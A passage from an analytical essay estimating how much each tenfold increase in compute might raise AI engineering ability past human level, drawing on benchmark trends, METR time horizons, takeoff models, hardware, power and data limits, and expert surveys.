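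| Tenfold increases | At 0.5 SD each | At 1.2 SD each | At 3 SD each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 SD, rank 617,000 | 1.2 SD, rank 230,000 | 3 SD, rank 2,700 |
| 2 | 1 SD, rank 317,000 | 2.4 SD, rank 16,000 | 6 SD, best of 500 such professions |
| 4 | 2 SD, rank 46,000 | 4.8 SD, about the best person | 12 SD |
| 6 | 3 SD, rank 2,700 | 7.2 SD, best of 1.7 million such professions | 18 SD |

With Greenblatt's value, two tenfold increases take a system from the level of a median engineer to that of a very good one, whom about 16,000 people still surpass. After four, the system roughly equals the best engineer alive, and it becomes clearly superhuman only with further increases. If each tenfold increase adds 3 SD, the system matches the best engineer after fewer than two. If each adds 0.5 SD, that takes about ten, and thousands of people are still better than the system after six.

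The rank version gives a similar answer, though its estimates rise faster than the 1.2 SD version's at first and then fall far behind. Applied from the median, which is below the range where Greenblatt thinks it holds, two tenfold increases take the system to rank 2,500, four take it to about sixth, and six make it the best in about 64 such professions combined.

The SD figures lose their meaning well before the bottom of the table. Greenblatt guesses that human variation runs out at 7 to 9 SD above the median because of the brain's physical limits. If so, an engineer at 12 or 18 SD is a mathematical extrapolation beyond any possible person. It is reasonable to describe such a system as "far past the best", but we can't infer from the number what it could build.

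All of these figures are also based on treating engineering as one skill, so they overstate the improvement in overall job performance if a weaker skill, such as memory, improves more slowly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve on more tests than Greenblatt used. Since a single test covers only a narrow range of ability, they need to combine many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale with a formula much like the one behind Elo ratings:

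score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using release dates or compute. The estimated capability of the best models still rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

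Epoch AI regularly updates a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning training had improved by only 6 points a year.

Effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so 14 points a year is also roughly 14 points per tenfold increase. The earlier trend would give only 6. Unless effective compute suddenly began to grow more than twice as fast, the return to a tenfold increase more than doubled when developers began to put serious effort into reasoning, so it depends on how they use the compute. The return could rise like that again, or it could fall back once RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

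Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gives a rough check on how much size alone contributes. If the models in a family are trained on the same text, one with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the training compute. The table shows how many points each family gained per tenfold increase in parameters, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Family | Among the smaller models | Among the larger models |
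|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27 points (7 to 13 billion parameters) | 11 points (13 to 70 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 points (8 to 70 billion) | 5 points (70 to 405 billion) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 26 points (0.5 to 3 billion) | 12 points (3 to 32 billion) |

In each family the gain falls by more than half among the larger models. This is expected from the pretraining formula, because adding parameters without adding text reduces only one part of the error. The individual figures are very uncertain. Many scores have a margin of error of five points or more in each direction, and one Llama 2 model scores slightly below another with less than half as many parameters. Still, the figures suggest that developers could not have gained 14 points a year just by enlarging their models.

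Epoch AI's table has no human scores, so points don't convert directly into SDs, but Greenblatt's comparisons allow a crude conversion. GPT-4 scored about 13 points more than an early version of GPT-3.5 and did 1.2 SD better on the exams, so 14 points would be about 1.3 SD. But o1 scored only 7 points more than o1-preview, and o3 only 4 points more than o1, while each step was worth about 1 SD in the contests. At that rate, 14 points would be 2 to 3 SD. The estimates differ because OpenAI trained the o-series models especially on mathematics and programming, which the contests test. An overall score doesn't measure how fast a system is improving at a particular profession.

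Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, and Gemini models did the reverse. Benchmarks also leave out much of what a job involves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which the organisation gave six models some of its own real tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index. A top score therefore did not guarantee that a model could perform as well as the staff of an ordinary research organisation, a level close to the starting point of the engineer question.

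### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and have AI systems try the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

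Ho and colleagues found that time horizons rise exponentially with their measure of capability, and that the relationship accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A year's progress on their scale multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives the most direct estimate per unit of compute. It fits a line to METR's horizons and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about 5 times as long. When only the four GPT models with both figures available were included, the fit was closer and the factor was 3.2.

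These factors are based on the amount of arithmetic in training, not on effective compute. Later models also had better algorithms, and the author could not separate their effect from that of added compute. Qwen2-72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. A tenfold increase in compute with no improvement in algorithms would presumably bring less than a fivefold gain. The analysis also lacks compute figures for o1, o3 and other important reasoning models. Commenters on the post noted that two reasoning models it did include were above the line through the GPT models, and that the slope would probably change once developers spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining. That is one reason the factor of 5 is lower than the 7.6 from recent yearly progress.

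A system can reach a longer time horizon by making fewer mistakes, without having better ideas. If its mistakes come at a steady rate and any one of them ruins the task, cutting that rate to a fifth makes the horizon five times as long. METR's measure does not distinguish this kind of improvement from an ability to find better solutions.

The blog post suggests that a system could count as weakly superintelligent if it did tasks that would take a person 100 years. Going from a horizon of one working week to 100 working years is an increase of about 5,000-fold. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 5, that takes a little over five tenfold increases, and if it multiplies the horizon by 3.2, a little over seven. But companies routinely have 50 engineers do 100 years' work in two years. A system with this horizon would match a medium-sized team, which is impressive for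 one program but is not evidence that it would be better than the team's best member at anything.

METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are long. Long tasks matter for this question because most of what distinguishes an outstanding engineer from a median one shows up over months, in systems that remain fast and easy to change. For now, the time-horizon trend is evidence of how quickly AI systems are approaching ordinary professional work, but it provides little evidence of how far they would go beyond it.

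### The AI Futures Project's step from experts to superintelligence

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the range above the best humans. It was built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The model defines a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines a superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

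In a profession of two million, the best person is about 4.9 SD above the median. Under this definition, a superintelligence would be another 9.8 SD higher, or 14.7 SD above the median. At 1.2 SD per tenfold increase, a system that started at the median would need about four tenfold increases to match the best person and about eight more to become superintelligent. At 3 SD, it would need about five in total to become superintelligent, and at 0.5 SD about 29. In Greenblatt's example, six tenfold increases take a system to about 6 SD above the human range, which is still well short of this standard.

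The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI systems that do AI research, rather than assuming a fixed gain for each tenfold increase. The most important quantity in the later stages is *research taste*, or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. With better taste, the same computing power produces more progress. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research.

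Suppose that each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If a doubling also makes research 1.8 times as productive, the next one takes less time. If it makes research only 1.3 times as productive, the next one takes longer, and progress fades until the developer adds more compute. In some of the group's simulations, AI systems go from replacing the best researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others they stall and need more hardware to reach superintelligence. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance that it does so within three years.

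These odds mostly concern AI research that speeds itself up. The outcome in which progress stalls is closer to the engineer question, because growth in compute then sets the pace. In that case the model's answer depends on its assumptions about the size of the gap and how fast taste improves. The group says that only some of the values it used are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, and it calls the step from skill at AI research to general skill very rough.

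AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an older forecast by the same group, estimated that getting from a system vastly better than the best human AI researcher to one much better than the best human at everything would take 95 years of research at a human pace. The 80% confidence interval ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The AI 2027 scenario completes this work in months only because it assumes that AI makes research hundreds of times faster.

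### Whether greater ability brings proportionately better results

A gain in SDs describes where a system stands relative to people, not how much it accomplishes. The world's top-ranked sprinter is only slightly faster than the 100th, while the year's best-selling novel may sell hundreds of times as many copies as the 100th.

Greenblatt thinks AI research resembles the second case. In his view, an AI company's best research scientist is much better than its median one at turning the company's computing power into progress. Since the returns to ability are still large just below the level of the best human, he concludes that they probably don't disappear as soon as a system passes that level.

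This pattern fits a simple model in which each additional SD multiplies a person's output by the same factor. If the best researcher in a field of two million produces ten times as much as the median one, that factor is about 1.6. Six tenfold increases in effective compute, at 1.2 SD each, would bring a system to 7.2 SD. The model applies the same factor beyond the human maximum, so this system would produce about three times as much as the best human researcher.

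Differences in output may not reflect differences in ability so closely. A researcher with an early success attracts better colleagues and gets more computing power, which lead to further successes. Luck also plays a part, because people call someone the best researcher partly because an idea happened to work. If ability alone accounts for a factor of about three in a tenfold advantage, each SD multiplies output by only 1.26. The system at 7.2 SD would then produce about 1.7 times as much as a human with the best researcher's ability and the same resources.

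Returns could also fade beyond the human range without any sign of it in data on human researchers. Suppose that each SD is worth a factor of 1.6 up to the level of the best human, that the next SD has half that effect on a logarithmic scale, and that each further SD has half the effect of the one before. The system at 7.2 SD would then produce about 1.45 times as much as the best human, and no amount of extra ability could raise that multiple above 1.6. Greenblatt acknowledges that returns could plausibly fall steeply only a little above the best humans, and notes that even the differences among people are hard to measure.

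How soon returns fade probably depends on the task. The limit on speeding up a program is the smallest number of operations that could do the job, and for a complicated program nobody knows how far current versions are from that limit. Predictions of what customers will want next year probably have much less room for improvement.

A system with a low ceiling on one task can sometimes reach the same goal another way. Greenblatt makes this general point, and the engineer's guess about customers is an example. A system that cannot predict which of ten designs customers will prefer could build all ten in an afternoon and let customers try them. It would succeed by building quickly and cheaply, even though its judgement was no better than a good human engineer's.

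## How many further tenfold increases are available

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SD, an AI engineer of median ability would need about four tenfold increases to match the best human engineer. Developers may not be able to achieve even four, because money, electricity and chips are limited, and the first human-level system may already use much of what they can obtain.

### The parts of effective compute

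Genewein and colleagues get their figure of roughly tenfold growth a year by multiplying three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that multiplying them compounds the errors.

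Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has almost the same figure for hardware, a gain of 49% a year since 2023. Its figure for spending is higher, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, so spending growth has probably accelerated. Multiplying Epoch AI's two factors gives 5.2, close to its separately reported figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more, from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year and sometimes higher.

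| Part | Yearly growth (Genewein and colleagues) | Other estimates | Years to a tenfold increase at the first rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 | 1.49 | 5.7 |
| Spending | 2.5 | 2.4 to 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.6 to 10 | 2.1 |
| Effective compute | About 10 | 6 to 52 | 1 |

The low end of the range in the bottom row is the product of all the low figures, and the high end is the product of all the high ones, so the true value is probably well inside the range. Of the three trends, growth in spending is the least able to continue. If spending stopped growing while the other two trends held, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about a year and a half.

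### Money

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. One more tenfold increase would bring Anthropic's spending to $400 billion a year, and a second would bring it to $4 trillion, roughly an eighth of what the United States produces. Spending that much is hard to imagine unless AI has become a large part of the economy by then.

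Funding might limit further tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. AI companies' revenue was then tripling each year, and at that pace it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. A weakly human-level system would also make more funding available, since a company that can sell the work of median professionals should earn far more than one that sells a chatbot. But investors have to pay in advance, and if each tenfold increase brought only a modest gain, they could lose interest long before the money ran out.

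Developers have also increased training compute by running training for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that the trend could end around 2027. A developer that trains for much more than a year finishes with a model built on outdated algorithms.

A developer could also move compute from experiments to the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Raising the share to 50% would make a run five times larger at no extra cost. But the developer could do this only once, and would have fewer experiments to guide the next model.

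### Electric power, chips and memory

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Such a run would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. But by 2030, chips should be about four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic should double the work done per watt, and the run should last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

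Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company could obtain between 2 and 45 gigawatts by 2030, a range so wide that power could either stop scaling early or barely limit it. At the time of the estimate, all the data centres in the United States together drew about 20 gigawatts on average. Today's largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt each, but a developer could spread one training run over many sites. Developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, while new power stations take three to five.

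Data-centre projects face local opposition as well as engineering problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Chip production depends on scarce supplies of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply a single training run with chips equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100s, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s.

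The supply of AI chips is nevertheless growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute for frontier models grows fivefold. Longer runs account for part of the difference. If runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year, and a share of 2% today would reach 64% in five years. Unless chip production speeds up, training compute will eventually have to grow at about the same rate as the supply of chips, and a tenfold increase will take two and a half years instead of 17 months.

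Adding chips also doesn't help if they sit idle. Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of chips, can take longer than the arithmetic itself. Epoch AI estimated a related limit from delays that no number of chips can remove, because each layer of a network must be computed after the one before it, and each training step after the previous step. With current designs, these delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, far above the other limits.

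### Text and its substitutes

By the Chinchilla rule, 400 times the compute requires about 20 times the text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade.

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total. After adjusting for data quality and repeated use, Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

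Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a detailed forum post, assumes a smaller supply of 200 trillion unique tokens. The largest model of 2028 would ideally train on 4.5 times that supply, and the largest of 2031 on 15 times. Nesov expects developers to repeat the same text up to four times and to build larger models than would otherwise be best. He guesses that the shortage will reduce the growth in effective compute between 2026 and 2028 from about 30-fold to 20-fold. That is a loss of less than a fifth of one tenfold increase, so a shortage of text would slow scaling but not stop it.

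Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could replace some of the missing text. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Genewein and colleagues see more promise in using extra compute to improve the output before training on it. For example, a model could work on a problem for hours, a checker could discard the failed attempts, and a successor could train on the rest. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way from its own searches. Reinforcement learning and simulations also turn compute into data. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that synthetic and multimodal data should make it possible to overcome the shortage.

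These substitutes work best where something can check the result, so a shortage of human data would slow an AI engineer's progress in judgement more than in coding.

### Dividing the largest feasible run by the largest known one

Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest feasible run by 2030 is 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratio is:

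2 × 10^29 / 5 × 10^26 = 400

There is room for a 400-fold increase, or 2.6 tenfold increases. That is about 1.4 times as many tenfold increases as there were between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The next table repeats the division for each limit.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Tenfold increases beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
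| Chips and memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Unavoidable delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3.8 to 5.3 |

Both numbers in the main calculation have weaknesses. Epoch AI estimated the largest feasible run in 2024, before much of the current building boom. Grok 4's training run is only the largest with a public estimate, and developers have probably trained larger models since. Nesov guesses that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train and that those of 2031 will take 2.2 × 10^29, which is 2.2 tenfold increases over about five years. His figures are one person's inferences from reports about chips and power, but they use newer information and lead to a similar answer.

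At least one of these increases needs no new construction. If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed of 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total.

Governments could make the later increases happen sooner. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a unified national project could reach 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 instead of the end of the decade. That would affect the timing of the increases much more than the number left.

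These estimates describe what industry could build by about 2030. They aren't permanent ceilings, because people will go on building power stations and chip factories after that. But if spending stopped growing and hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in raw compute would take almost six years.

### What the first human-level system costs

All 2.6 tenfold increases apply to the engineer question only if a training run of Grok 4's size is enough to produce a weakly human-level system. If human level requires 10^29 FLOP, developers will have used most of those increases to reach it, and a final run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would only double the compute, which is 0.3 of a tenfold increase.

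Better algorithms would leave room for more tenfold increases in both cases, because they lower the cost of reaching human level again. If that cost fell threefold a year, it would fall 81-fold in four years, adding 1.9 tenfold increases. The total would then be 4.5 for the cheap system and 2.2 for the expensive one. If each tenfold increase added 1.2 SD, the cheap system would end up slightly better than the best of two million engineers. The expensive one would reach about 2.6 SD above the median, and about 8,000 of those engineers would still be better.

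Ord's essay for Forethought similarly attributes the early enthusiasm for scaling to training runs being so cheap that a large company could still afford ones thousands of times larger. Because scaling worked, companies have since used up part of that room for growth. Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is four tenfold increases above GPT-4's training compute, and Grok 4 accounted for 1.4 of them.

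The cost of running a system matters as well as the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Falling prices overstate the technical gain, because competition between companies also lowers them.

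Hardware figures avoid that problem. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and communication between chips, which raw computing capacity doesn't measure. If better algorithms also make running a fixed model three times more efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, the same share of the world's chips could run 8 to 14 times as many copies each year as the year before.

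More capable models offset some of the gain because they cost more to run. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2028 will use six times as many parameters for each token as the largest model of 2026. Because chips will also be cheaper, each token would cost about 3.3 times as much. A developer therefore has to choose between running more copies of the older model and fewer copies of a better one.

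### Algorithmic progress as a borderline case

Small improvements to algorithms count as known techniques, but a large enough improvement would be a new paradigm. How much to trust the trend in these improvements depends on what it measures, and published estimates measure different things.

| Measurement | Gain a year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training with data and model size held fixed | 1.6 | 4.9 |
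| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1.3 |
| All stages of training | 10 | 1.0 |
| Catching up with a known level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The lowest estimates come from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and from his work with colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues take the tenfold figure from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached a given level of ability with the least compute. Developers of such models may be able to learn from stronger existing models, so the estimate is a poor guide to progress beyond the best system.

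*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement can be misleading because the estimates aren't directly comparable. One concerns the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the prices customers pay.

Much of this algorithmic progress may depend on more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablation experiments, removing one innovation at a time to measure its contribution. At small scale, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, these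 explain a gain of less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Further experiments showed that some innovations save more compute the larger the run is. Suppose a new network design is only as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute after that. At 10^26 FLOP, it is 64 times as efficient as the old design. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations of this kind.

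If they are right, multiplying the growth of algorithms by that of hardware and spending gives too optimistic a picture of what happens when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes C ten times as large, but raising A further has no effect. Algorithms better than that help only when the developer has more compute. Four years of threefold progress a year would then add less than the 1.9 tenfold increases in the earlier calculation.

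Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this conclusion. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs. Some progress at small scale has been rapid. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

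### AI labour in AI research

AI systems already do some of the work of improving algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

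Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such help could make progress accelerate without any more chips or researchers. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and a larger effort produces better algorithms. The process sustains its own acceleration if one trip around this loop gives back more than went in:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

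They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which would have to make research roughly ten times as productive, or, by their approximation, 15% more productive for each point.

Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that the company's models made them four times as productive. Those models scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had brought little or no clear gain in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimates were probably too high. They conclude that the feedback loops appear to be strengthening but are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

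The conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, with research effort unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point, and the staff's reported gain would exceed it. But if AI only doubled the staff's productivity, which is near the top of what technical workers reported in a separate METR survey, the gain would be about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold.

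An experiment by METR suggests that more AI labour soon brings smaller returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, kept bringing improvements for much longer.

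Stronger feedback might also raise some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI research could accelerate on narrow capabilities alone, since a computer can quickly test whether a program runs faster. The resulting systems might be exceptionally good at making software efficient but improve slowly at deciding what software to build.

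## Surveys and forecasts by experts

How much ability each tenfold increase adds matters more than how many increases are available, but there is little data on it. Several groups have therefore asked AI researchers for their overall judgement. Newspapers mostly report when researchers expect human-level AI to arrive, which is a separate question from what happens afterwards. A researcher could expect human-level AI in 2090 and far better systems a year later, or human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of little progress.

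### Machines "vastly better than humans at all professions"

AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys, and invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that some machine intelligence will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. AI Impacts explains the phrase as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

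*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the sample for the first edition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the median answers for the first two editions, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives those for the third.

| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
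| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 10% | 60% |

Each participant saw only some of the questions, so the 2023 medians come from 282 people. AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covers that edition's results on dates and risks but gives no figure for this question.

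The typical respondent considers vastly better machines unlikely within two years but more likely than not within thirty. If the chance were the same every year, 10% over two years would grow to 79% over thirty. The median answer for thirty years was only 60%, which suggests that respondents think a rapid advance would come early if it came at all, although the two medians may reflect different people's answers.

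The words "or vastly cheaper" make the answers hard to interpret. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year, as they recently have for a given benchmark score, HLMI would be 25 to 100 times cheaper after two years without getting any better. Anyone who took the wording literally should have answered well above 10%. Most respondents were therefore probably thinking of ability, but there is no way to confirm that from the survey.

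HLMI is also a much higher starting point than a weakly human-level system, since it has to beat people even at the tasks it does worst. Thirty years is long enough for new paradigms and self-improving research, so the two-year answer is more relevant to known techniques.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group how likely it was that technological progress would become dramatically faster after HLMI, for example by a factor of ten. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, both higher than the median answers about vastly better machines. The two sets of answers are compatible if a huge number of fast copies of a system could transform research without any single copy being much better than a good scientist.

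### Two earlier polls

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterward. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty years.

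The sample favoured people who already took the idea seriously. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. The medians for those 29 were lower, at 5% and 50%.

The same 2017 paper describes a poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, when superintelligence would arrive. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Someone who picked "more than 25 years" could have expected a long wait for human-level AI, a long wait after it, or both, so the poll provides little evidence about how much time respondents expected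 between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Whether today's methods could produce human-level AI

An AAAI panel's March 2025 report on the future of AI research included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this figure as evidence that scaling is close to its limit.

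It does not answer the engineer question, which starts from a system already at human level. If today's systems lack something essential, the first human-level system will have it, and developers will then scale that system up. For example, a Go expert in 2005 could have correctly doubted that the programs of the day would ever beat a champion, even on faster computers. That doubt would not have helped predict how fast AlphaGo Zero, which used a different method, would pass the champions a decade later.

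Adding the missing part could even make the next step larger. If a system has superb coding skills but its memory keeps it below the level of a median engineer, fixing the memory might take it straight past most engineers. However, some reasons for answering "no" would also apply above human level. A researcher who thinks neural networks can only recombine what people have written should also expect scaling to bring little improvement beyond the best people.

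Researchers were less certain in a more recent poll by the publication Cybernews, though it used a different question and a much smaller sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, says that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. Random error alone could shift the first figure by about ten percentage points. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and 6% said the same of superintelligence, which the poll defined as AI considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields. So some of these researchers believe that AI has reached human level but has not gone far past it.

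### Metaculus forecasts of the gap

Metaculus user casens (2021) asked forecasters how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far past the best humans (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). The median forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 months in July 2025, and 32.6 months in October 2025, when there were 332 forecasters.

Forecasters disagreed widely. In July 2025, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years, and forecasters gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than 50 years. In November 2024, they gave a slightly lower chance to a gap that long, though the median was a year longer.

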